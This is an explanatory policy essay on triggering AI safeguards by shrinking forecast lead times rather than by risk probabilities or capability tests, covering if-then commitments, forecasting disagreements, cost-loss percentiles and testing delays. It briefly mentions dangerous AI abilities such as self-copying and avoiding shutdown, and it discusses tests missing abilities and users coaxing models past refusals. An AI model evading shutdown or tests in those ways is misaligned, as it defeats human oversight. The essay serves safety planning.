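# Using shrinking lead-time estimates rather than probabilities to trigger AI safeguards

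## What is a lead-time trigger?

A lead-time trigger is a rule about when to start protecting people against a danger from artificial intelligence (AI). A company or government picks a dangerous ability that AI does not yet have and fixes a length of time, say eighteen months. Once forecasters estimate that AI will gain the ability within that time, the company or government must begin work on a protective measure. The estimated time remaining is the *lead time*. It falls by a month every month if the expected date stays the same, and faster if forecasters bring that date forward.

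The proposal, which has no single author, combines forecasts of AI progress with a kind of promise that AI companies began publishing in 2023. People can apply the rule without estimating the probability of a disaster or waiting for a model to show the ability in a test.

### Thresholds, safeguards and if-then commitments

Those promises start from a *capability threshold*, a stated level of AI ability at which a particular serious harm becomes feasible. The usual example is biological weapons. Few people know how to make one, and even fewer would want to, but a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would offer that knowledge to anyone with access to the model. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives rough numbers for a malicious user with a college education, no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A model crosses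 the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as stronger security, limits on access, or a halt in development. In Karnofsky's example, the developer must stop users from coaxing the advice out of the model. It must also stop thieves from copying the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot do both should neither release such a model nor keep a copy of it.

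An *if-then commitment* is a promise of the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place". *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) urged the major AI companies to make such commitments to cover the time until regulation was ready. Karnofsky worked on the idea that year with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the first company policies came out late in the year. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies of their own. These policies are collectively called *safety frameworks*.

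Much of the appeal of these commitments is that people can sign them while disagreeing about when, or whether, AI will be able to help build weapons. Someone who expects it next year can accept a commitment because it should bring strong protections soon, while someone who expects it never to happen can accept the same commitment because it should require little more than some testing. The commitments have also affected how companies release models. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons.

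### Four possible triggers

A *trigger* is the condition that obliges someone to put a safeguard in place. At least four kinds are possible, each measuring something different.

A *probability trigger* sets a ceiling on the estimated chance of harm within a stated period. Older industries use such ceilings. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that in American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, enforced by outside assessors. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The period matters as much as the percentage, since a company that stayed exactly at that cap for a year would run a risk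 of about 11 percent.

Under a *capability trigger*, the obligation begins when tests show that a model has reached a specified capability threshold. Most safety frameworks use this kind of trigger. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, also describes them as the most common type. Koessler and colleagues consider a limit on risk more principled, but because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, they advise companies to use risk limits to help set capability thresholds and then to decide mainly by capability.

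In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The threshold is a capability trigger because meeting it requires stronger safeguards under OpenAI's framework.

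A *lead-time trigger* uses a forecast instead of a test result. The forecast is an *arrival date*, the date on which forecasters expect an AI system to first cross the threshold. This date usually involves a probability, since forecasters often mean the date by which they see a 50% chance of this happening. But that probability covers only when the ability will appear, not whether anyone would misuse it or how many people would die.

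The closest forerunner of a lead-time trigger is a planning exercise in the Carnegie Endowment paper. Karnofsky imagines a company reasoning, "We expect AI models with the tripwire capabilities in N years", and then staffing its safety teams to be ready by that date. "Tripwire" is Karnofsky's word for a capability threshold that sets off a commitment. In this exercise, N helps managers plan. Under a lead-time trigger, the company would have to start preparing once N fell below a set number of years.

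The *shortening rate* is the number of months by which the forecast arrival date moves earlier per calendar month. At a rate of zero, the forecast date stays the same. At a rate of one, lead time shrinks by two months every month, one because a month has passed and one because the forecast date has moved a month earlier. Real revisions can be much larger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before. That is a shortening rate of about thirteen. Forecasters also move dates later, which makes the rate negative.

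Sarma and colleagues also give a reason to watch the shortening rate separately. They consider the general shift toward earlier dates a highly robust signal, since surveys, prediction markets and models all show it, but consider any specific predicted date a weak one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to a shortening-rate trigger. For AI that automates AI research, it proposes measuring progress, establishing the normal trend, and treating a model that breaks the trend as having crossed the threshold. This measures the speed of AI progress, whereas the shortening rate measures movement in forecasts.

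Some laws use another measure, the amount of computing power used to train a model. Koessler and colleagues regard it as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They consider it too crude for deciding which safeguards a model needs, so it is not an alternative to any of the four.

A lead-time trigger therefore has to improve on both probability triggers, which few companies use, and the established practice of testing models and acting on the results. The difficulty of putting a probability on an AI catastrophe is an argument against probability triggers only.

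### One case under all four

A hypothetical company shows how far apart the triggers can be. Its threshold is a model that can guide a novice through building a biological weapon. Its safeguard is security strong enough to stop a determined group from stealing the model's weights, which takes twelve months to build. Every six months, the company collects forecasts, asks assessors for the chance of a catastrophe, and tests its best model. The assessors assume that if a model crosses the threshold without the safeguard in place, there is a 1.5 percent chance that this leads to a catastrophe within the same year. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe, they multiply that figure by the chance that a model crosses the threshold in the next twelve months.

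| Month | Expected month of crossing | Lead time (months) | Shortening rate over the past six months | Chance of catastrophe in the next twelve months | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 0 | 0.06% | Below threshold |
| 6 | 33 | 27 | 0.5 | 0.15% | Below threshold |
| 12 | 29 | 17 | 0.67 | 0.45% | Below threshold |
| 18 | 26 | 8 | 0.5 | 1.2% | Below threshold |
| 24 | Crossed | 0 | 0.33 | 1.5% | Threshold reached |

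Suppose the shortening-rate trigger is set at half a month per month. It fires at month 6, and the new security is ready at month 18, six months before the model crosses the threshold. A lead-time trigger set at eighteen months fires at month 12, and the security is ready at month 24, just as the model crosses the threshold. The forecast at month 12 was seventeen months, five months too long, and the security was ready in time only because the trigger allowed more time than the building work needed. A probability trigger set at 1 percent fires at month 18, which leaves the weights exposed for six months. The capability trigger fires at month 24 and leaves them exposed for a year, unless the company stops work on the model until the security is ready.

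The order depends on the numbers chosen. If the assessors had put the chance of catastrophe after a crossing at 4 percent, the probability trigger would have fired at month 12, together with the lead-time trigger. If the forecasters had stuck to month 36 throughout, the lead-time trigger would have fired at month 18 and the shortening-rate trigger would never have fired. If a model had unexpectedly crossed the threshold at month 8, only a test would have caught it, because the latest forecast would still have put the crossing more than two years away.

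### Why time matters

Success in the example depends on *response time*, the time needed to decide on a safeguard, build it and put it into use. If work starts when a test first shows the danger, a safeguard that takes a year to build arrives a year late. It may arrive even later, because tests can miss an ability that a model already has. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) treats the delay between a model gaining a dangerous ability and a test detecting it as a separate quantity to estimate, and warns that this delay may be large where testing has been limited.

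If-then commitments are especially exposed to the problem because they exist for slow safeguards. Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* that a developer can adopt a quick, cheap measure as soon as the risk it removes looks plausible, without an elaborate commitment. The commitments are for measures such as strong protection of model weights, which may take long planning, or reliable resistance to users who try to trick a model out of its refusals, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The AI company Anthropic has said that several of its teams had to expand hiring greatly to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time.

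Governments may be slower still. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) rated whether a state could use various emergency powers and functions quickly enough in a range of imagined AI crises. In the vast majority of cases, they judged that it could not unless it had prepared beforehand. This is only slight evidence that governments are slow, because the team did the rating itself and covered only 13 of 65 functions.

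One reply from defenders of capability triggers is to leave a buffer, so that the safeguard becomes due when tests suggest that the threshold is near. This helps, and the Carnegie Endowment paper notes that some companies already do it. But a buffer is measured in capability, so the number of months' notice it gives depends on how fast models are improving. A buffer that gives a year's notice at one pace of progress gives six months at twice that pace. The company therefore still needs to estimate lead time to know whether the buffer is long enough. Astra's approach to its threshold appeared brief to the public. On 18 August 2026, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the model had neared the Critical level, and OpenAI announced two weeks later that the model had reached it.

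The stronger reply is that a developer can pause both release and further development of the model until the safeguard is ready. If companies reliably did this, starting late on a safeguard would delay them and cost them money but would not endanger anyone, and they would have little need for forecasts. Mengesha and colleagues praise if-then commitments for specifying who acts and how "without needing to predict when".

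Much therefore depends on whether a company would really halt development for a year. Mengesha and colleagues observe that commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint, and Karnofsky accepts that early commitments may need an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to pull ahead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so a twelve-month halt would use up the entire lead. Starting the work a year earlier makes the promise easier to keep because the halt becomes shorter or unnecessary.

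Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to the capabilities models have demonstrated. They are also wary of automatic tripwires of any kind, because people dispute what a milestone means even as AI passes it. Yet they advise governments to plan these measures around the shorter plausible timelines, and they concede that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest ones.

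## Why not trigger safeguards by the probability of harm?

Nuclear and aviation regulators already base safeguards on the probability of harm, which seems a natural choice because safeguards exist to prevent harm. This is difficult for AI because the worst harms have never happened, and people who try to estimate their probability arrive at very different figures.

### Can anyone estimate the chance of extinction?

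In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only by past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgement. Insurers use past cases when they price a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Extinction caused by AI has no similar cases, and the stand-ins that forecasters have tried, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones, but nobody has an equivalent model of technology and politics. Forecasts of extinction caused by AI therefore rest on personal judgement,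 which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good track record is often why people trust a forecaster, but it is little help in judging forecasts of very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters answering different sets of questions. One always gives the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. They ask how many questions it would take before the first forecaster had a 95 percent chance of getting the better score.

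The two forecasters behave differently on only about one question in a hundred, and even there the expected difference in score is tiny. If the floor is ε, their average scores differ by an amount of order ε² under a logarithmic scoring rule. Luck on the other questions hides that gap, and its effect on the average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions, so telling the forecasters apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ questions. For a floor of 1 percent, that is a hundred million questions. Under the Brier score, which squares the error, the gap is of order ε³ and the number needed is about a trillion. Giving both forecasters the same questions would cancel much of the luck and reduce the number to roughly a hundred thousand, still far more than anyone could ask about AI.

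A probability trigger has a serious defect because its result can depend on who assesses the risk. Under a cap of 1 percent a month, an assessor who habitually rounds tiny risks up to 2 percent would stop a company that a more exact assessor would leave alone, and nobody could realistically tell from their track records which assessor was more accurate.

The objection is narrower than the essay's title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned with governments that restrict people's freedom, which they think must be able to justify this to citizens who reasonably disagree. They accept that forecasts may help companies with private decisions, and a voluntary safety framework is a set of private decisions. They are also writing about extinction, for which evidence is scarcest. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that cyber intrusions are common enough to yield statistics,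 so a probability trigger for AI-assisted hacking would at least have some data behind it. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

Critics replied within weeks. An episode of the podcast Doom Debates, *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), attributed the essay's argument to a misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of confidence. This misreads Narayanan and Kapoor, who object to these particular probabilities because they lack support, not to assigning probabilities to unique events in principle. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended such probabilities as useful for policy, partly because they let people see who consistently predicts AI progress well. But that is a reason to forecast AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor already support,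 and the extinction figures remain just as hard to check.

Aryeh Englander made a more damaging point in the discussion on AI Snake Oil. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk.

Another reader commented on the essay that the chance of an asteroid killing everyone is lower if the forecaster assumes people will deflect it, but that is no reason not to deflect it. Asteroid forecasters can avoid this problem by leaving human action out of the forecast, but AI forecasters can't, because there is no AI without human action. The problem matters especially for triggers. An assessor who expects a company to add strong safeguards may report a low risk, and then the trigger does not fire and the company has no obligation to add them. Lead times are less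 affected, because guarding a model's weights does not change what the model can do.

### Two attempts to reach agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons or *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. They worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages, and could win prizes for good written arguments. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pick winners, they scored long-range answers by how well each person predicted the other participants' forecasts.

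Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these median forecasts from 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Extinction here includes any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

| AI causes extinction by | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% | 200 |
| 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% | 37 |
| 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The groups' estimates are closest for 2100, but a trigger would use estimates for only the next year or few years, where the groups are furthest apart. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves. A quarter put the risk by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25 percent or less.

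Probability estimates may depend partly on how the question is worded. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. In the discussion under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee expected the effect to be smaller among tournament participants but could not say by how much.

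Few participants changed their minds over four months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they looked for evidence to support what they already thought, since the risk of an embarrassing correction was decades away. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Accuracy hasn't settled who is right either. After 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that people's accuracy on them had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk.

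In April and May 2023, the institute tried again with people chosen because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried expert 31. They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. The sceptics had little to do with that fall. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

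Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so the disagreement did not come from misunderstanding. The participants also looked for questions, answerable by 2030, that might bring them together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer could be expected to narrow the gap of nearly 23 percentage points by little more than one point. If a company waits for its assessors to agree on the probability of catastrophe, its safeguards could be delayed for a very long time.

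### The case for probabilities

Other industries nevertheless use limits on risk. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Many industries have a similar middle band.

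Koessler and colleagues see advantages in using such limits for AI. A limit on risk addresses harm directly, whereas an alarming capability may turn out to be harmless. It measures the risks from hacking and biological weapons on one scale, so a company can spend consistently on both, and it lets the company find the cheapest way to stay below the limit. It also makes it harder for managers to see an estimate first and then decide it is acceptable.

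AI lacks the accident data that some of these industries have, and the industries set very different limits. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year. A company subject to a limit also benefits from estimating its own risk as low. To counter this, Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors, or having a different assessor evaluate each step of a biological attack, from the idea to the release.

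The forecasters' disagreement would matter less if the limit were strict enough that even the sceptics' estimate exceeded it. Their estimate of 0.12 percent by 2100 averages about 16 in a million per year, well above the level that the British nuclear industry treats as broadly acceptable. One sceptic in the institute's study thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy as a 25 percent chance. But a trigger set that low has already fired, so a company cannot use it to decide which safeguard to start on this year and which can wait.

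Koessler and colleagues therefore give probability a supporting role. Someone sets a limit, for instance on expected deaths. Analysts then trace how a model's abilities could cause such deaths, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where they estimate the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. American nuclear regulators similarly use risk goals to judge whether plants need new general requirements. If a later estimate exceeds the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, but it would not decide what to do next from the estimate alone.

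The same division of labour suits a lead-time trigger. A forecast of when AI will gain an ability is useful only if the ability is worth worrying about, which depends on how likely it is to lead to harm. Someone still has to judge how likely harm is, but mainly when choosing the threshold and the safeguard, rather than every few months when checking whether the trigger has fired.

### Do lead times escape the same faults?

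Lead-time triggers avoid the question people seem to disagree about most, which is how likely catastrophe is. In the eight-week study, the median sceptic saw a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields, and the median worried participant saw an 88 percent chance. But their estimates of the chance that catastrophe would follow differed more than a hundredfold.

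The tournament supports the same conclusion. In a follow-up survey reported by Hadshar, participants supposed that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace human labour or had transformed the world to a similar degree. On that assumption, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 percent and experts at 6 percent. Among respondents, the assumption narrowed the gap between the two groups only from about ninefold to sixfold.

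However, people who agree that an ability will arrive this century can still disagree about the year, and a lead-time trigger needs at least an approximate year. When the institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Counting from 2023, the sceptics' lead time is about nineteen times as long. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar problem within a single survey of AI researchers, whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording the same definition can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

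These events are distant and vaguely defined. On 45 shorter-range indicators in the tournament, the participants most and least concerned about AI agreed to a surprising extent, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of the institute's announcement. That favours thresholds that are near and precisely defined, but a precise threshold can still be uninformative. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. The forecasters' combined answer was 96 percent, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with it because the question counted only performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They considered that definition too weak to mean much for policy. A company could estimate the lead time to such a threshold very accurately and still learn little about when to strengthen its security.

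Forecasts of dates can at least be scored within a few years, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to do so again. A model first crosses any given threshold only once, so a forecaster's track record has to come from other milestones. Sarma and colleagues warn that skill on short, precise questions may not carry over to long, vague ones. Early results also show that both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, an error that would make a lead-time trigger fire late.

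A single date can also hide how little its author knows. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. At least one face in six has a star, which Lohn calls the *belief* in a star. Up to four in six could have one, which is the *plausibility*. Going by the faces already seen, someone might put the probability at one in three. Similarly, a 25 percent chance of catastrophe can come from an expert who has evidence on everything, a quarter of it pointing to catastrophe. It can also come from an expert who is 99.6 percent ignorant, with 0.1 percent of evidence for catastrophe and 0.3 percent against. The first expert considers catastrophe mostly implausible, while the second can hardly rule it out.

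Lohn proposes asking how strong the evidence is on each side. Assessors could do the same for dates, because an estimate of "eighteen months" may rest on a long, steady trend or on very little evidence. A cautious company could then set its trigger by the earliest date that the evidence does not rule out.

### Planning without a forecast

Some researchers would rather not depend on forecasts at all. Mengesha and colleagues criticise governments for what they call "predict-then-act", in which officials rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but officials did not plan for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, and the response to COVID-19 was ineffective. A lead-time rule could fail in the same way if a company closely watched the forecast for biological weapons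 but then faced a danger it had not listed.

Mengesha and colleagues propose choosing scenarios for variety rather than likelihood. They consider four kinds of crisis: AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each kind, they aim to cover all eight combinations of three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm. They then rate government actions in each scenario by whether they would apply, whether officials could take them in time, and whether anything else could replace them. Finally, they rank the actions under several strategies, such as favouring those that help in the most scenarios without backfiring.

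In a small pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy. The exception was a strategy that counted only actions able to stop a crisis outright. Under that strategy, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use ranked first, qualifying in 32 percent. The researchers consider these rankings tentative. If the pattern holds in a larger study, a government could start on the most widely useful preparations before anyone agreed on a probability or a date.

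The method helps much less with timing. A government that cannot afford everything on its list must decide what to build first. Mengesha and colleagues themselves want the government to revisit its plans whenever conditions reach signposts agreed in advance, and a shrinking lead time could be one of those signposts.

Sarma and colleagues put little trust in any single predicted date, and they point out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They tie security policy to demonstrated capabilities, but still plan around the shorter plausible timelines because being caught unprepared by a dangerous ability would be far worse than building testing facilities too early. They acknowledge that precautions also have downsides, including rules that favour large companies over start-ups and research that nobody ever pursues. They also note that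 arguing for precautions because being unprepared is worse could, taken to extremes, justify almost any precaution.

Planning for the shorter plausible timelines still requires a forecast, because someone has to judge which timelines are plausible and notice when they change. The forecast matters more for some measures than for others. Sarma and colleagues think technical expertise and facilities for testing models are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, so a government can start on them now without a trigger. Aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only if dangerous AI is close. For measures like these, Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state their assumptions about timing and build in ways to reassess them as evidence accumulates. A lead-time trigger would also require decision-makers to act when a reassessment shortens the estimated lead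 time.

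## How would a lead-time rule be calculated?

How short the lead time must become before anyone has to act depends on how long the safeguard takes and how much risk of being late people will accept. A forecast covers many possible dates, so a company must first decide which of them to act on. It can do this by choosing a *percentile*. The 25th percentile of lead time is the period within which forecasters see a 25 percent chance that AI will gain the ability, and the 50th percentile is the median. The company also estimates its response time and adds a margin, in case the work overruns or the forecast turns out too long. The rule is then:

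*Start work on the safeguard once the chosen percentile of lead time is no longer than response time plus margin.*

Suppose forecasters see a 10 percent chance that AI will gain the ability within 9 months, a 25 percent chance within 15 months and a 50 percent chance within 24 months. The safeguard takes 12 months and the company allows a 3-month margin, so its rule is to start once the lead time falls to 15 months. If it uses the median of 24 months, it waits. If it uses the 25th percentile of 15 months, it starts today. If it uses the 10th percentile of 9 months, it should have started about six months ago.

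A company that starts today will have the safeguard in month 12. A straight line between the forecasters' figures gives about an 18 percent chance that AI gains the ability before then. Unless forecasters bring their dates forward, a company that uses the median will wait at least nine months to start, so its safeguard will be ready in month 21 at the earliest. Today's forecast gives about a 42 percent chance that AI gains the ability by then.

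The wait could exceed nine months because every month without the ability rules out some of the earliest dates and pushes the median slightly later. In the extreme case, where an ability is equally likely to appear in any month however long people have already waited, lead time never falls. The rule therefore suits abilities that forecasters can see approaching. The rule also ignores the shortening rate. Cryptographers make a similar comparison, called Mosca's inequality, when deciding how soon to replace codes that a quantum computer could break.

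### The same rule as a probability

Let W be the response time plus a margin, in months, and let F(t) be the probability that AI gains the ability within t months. The p-th percentile of lead time is at most W exactly when F(W) is at least p%.

This follows because F(t) never falls as t grows, since an arrival within 9 months is also an arrival within 15. The p-th percentile is the shortest time at which F reaches p, so if F(W) is at least p, the percentile is at most W. Conversely, if the percentile is at most W, then F reached p by time W and cannot have fallen since, so F(W) is at least p.

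In the example, W is 15 months and the chance of arrival within 15 months is 25 percent. Both versions of the rule give the same answer at every percentile:

| Percentile used | Lead time at that percentile | Is it at most 15 months? | Is 25% at least the chosen percentage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 9 months | Yes | Yes |
| 25th | 15 months | Yes | Yes |
| 50th | 24 months | No | No |

Weather forecasters use the same equivalence. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (Ben Bouallègue, Pinson and Friederichs, 2015) shows that people who act on a percentile of rainfall make the same decisions as people who act on the probability of rain, if they choose matching levels. Someone who takes precautions whenever the chance of rain is at least 10 percent can look instead at the 90th percentile of rainfall. A company that acts on a 10 percent chance would look at the 10th percentile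 of lead time, because the danger is a short lead time, whereas with rain it is a large amount.

A lead-time trigger is therefore a kind of probability trigger that uses the probability that an ability will arrive but not the probability that harm will follow. Assessors at the hypothetical company with the biological weapons threshold assumed a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe after a crossing, so their estimate of the risk reaches a limit of 1 percent when the chance of a crossing within twelve months reaches two in three. The company would get the same result by acting when the 67th percentile of lead time falls to twelve months. If the assessors put the chance of catastrophe at 4 percent, the equivalent rule would use the 25th percentile. If they put it at 0.5 percent, their estimate would never reach the limit, even if they were certain that a model was about to cross the threshold.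 Under a lead-time rule, these differences over the chance of catastrophe would not move the trigger.

The equivalence means that anyone who thinks nobody can put a probability on AI progress has to reject a 25th percentile too, since it is a probability expressed in months. A company also needs more than a median from its forecasters, because the early, unlikely dates matter most. The proof assumes that all the forecasters' answers fit on one curve, but rewording a question can shift the answer by years. A company should therefore fix the exact question in advance, including whether it asks for a date or a probability.

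### Which percentile?

Meteorologists use the *cost-loss rule* to decide when a forecast justifies a precaution. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on weather forecasting with machine learning, traces this standard rule to work from 1952 and 1977. Suppose a precaution costs C whether or not the bad event happens. Without the precaution, the event causes a loss L, so the average loss is the probability of the event times L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when the probability exceeds C divided by L. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to AI answers that may contain a fault. If the chance of a fault is 30 percent, a person should review the answer when a review costs 20 percent of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40 percent.

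A company planning a safeguard could start a month later, so it should compare the cost and benefit of waiting. Suppose that having the safeguard a month sooner costs $5 million, and that each month with a dangerous model and no safeguard causes an average loss of $20 million. Waiting saves the company $5 million for certain, and adds a month of exposure only if AI gains the ability before the safeguard is ready. Waiting is no longer worthwhile once the chance of that reaches 5 divided by 20, or 25 percent. By the equivalence above, this happens when the 25th percentile of lead time falls to the response time.

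Ben Bouallègue and colleagues show that when costs grow in proportion to the amount of protection and losses grow in proportion to the amount of damage, the best level of protection is always a percentile of the forecast. The ratio of cost to loss determines which percentile.

The company should use the 10th percentile if a month of exposure costs $50 million, and the median if it costs $10 million. A company that plans around the median is therefore assuming that a month without protection costs only twice as much as a month with it, which is hard to believe for a model that helps people build biological weapons.

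Realistic losses can make the right percentile very low. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and an unprotected model has a 1.5 percent chance per year of causing one, each month of exposure costs an average of $1.25 billion. For a safeguard that costs $5 million a month, the right percentile is 0.4. No forecaster can estimate such a small chance reliably, so the company should probably start now. For a drastic measure that costs $300 million a month, such as a halt in development, the right percentile is 24, and a forecast can help with the decision. Each safeguard therefore needs its own percentile as well as its own response time.

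The result also depends on whose losses the calculation includes. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme to secure AI systems, Nevo argues that AI companies bear only a fraction of the potential harm if someone steals or tampers with their systems. A company that counts only its own losses will choose too high a percentile and start too late.

The cost-loss rule assumes that forecasts are reliable, meaning that events given a 25 percent chance happen about a quarter of the time. When forecasts are unreliable, Ben Bouallègue and colleagues advise adjusting the trigger to match how often the event has actually followed such forecasts, but AI forecasters have few past cases for this. The rule also minimises average cost over many decisions. That suits a power company that consults the weather forecast every day, but a society facing a disaster it could not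 recover from has reason to choose a lower percentile. The simple version of the rule also assumes that the safeguard works completely. If it prevents only half the loss, the right percentile doubles.

The estimated loss also depends on how likely harm is, so people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe will disagree about the percentile, though they need to settle it only once. In the example, raising the monthly loss from $20 million to $50 million moves the starting date about six months earlier.

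### What response time includes

Response time also has to include delays in testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the interval between important changes in AI systems with the time needed to assess and respond to a change. If changes come faster than responses, safeguards may still work, because existing restrictions may cover the new system and the company can postpone its release. But a safeguard that takes a year to build has to work for the models that exist a year from now.

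For testing, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* offers a simple model of the delay. It places dangerous abilities on a single scale and assumes that tests can miss an ability but never report one that is absent. Tests that cover the scale more thoroughly have a higher detection rate, k. Once an AI system is d levels past the threshold, the chance that tests have not yet revealed the crossing is e^(−kd), where e is about 2.718. At a rate of 0.5 per level, that chance is 61 percent one level past the threshold and 8 percent five levels past it.

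In one illustration, AI advances one level per time step on a ten-level scale, and the threshold is level five. Quadrupling the detection rate cuts the average delay from 1.5 steps to 0.5. If each step took four months, the company would learn of the crossing after two months on average instead of six.

Weak testing beyond the threshold causes a worse problem. When the detection rate drops to 0.1 from level six upward, the weaker set of tests has a 40 percent chance of missing the crossing altogether. The average delay falls to 1.27 steps, but only because it leaves out the crossings that nobody detects. A company that reported only its average delay would therefore look better prepared than it was. The researchers chose all these numbers for illustration.

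Late tests can delay safeguards even under a lead-time trigger, which should start the work before AI crosses the threshold. Forecasters judge how close AI is to a threshold partly from test results. If tests run six months behind, the estimated lead time may be about six months too long, so the margin has to cover this error.

Testing may also slow down when the answer matters most. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. When the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established whether the model needed stronger protections against helping people make weapons. It switched those protections on anyway to avoid the testing delay.

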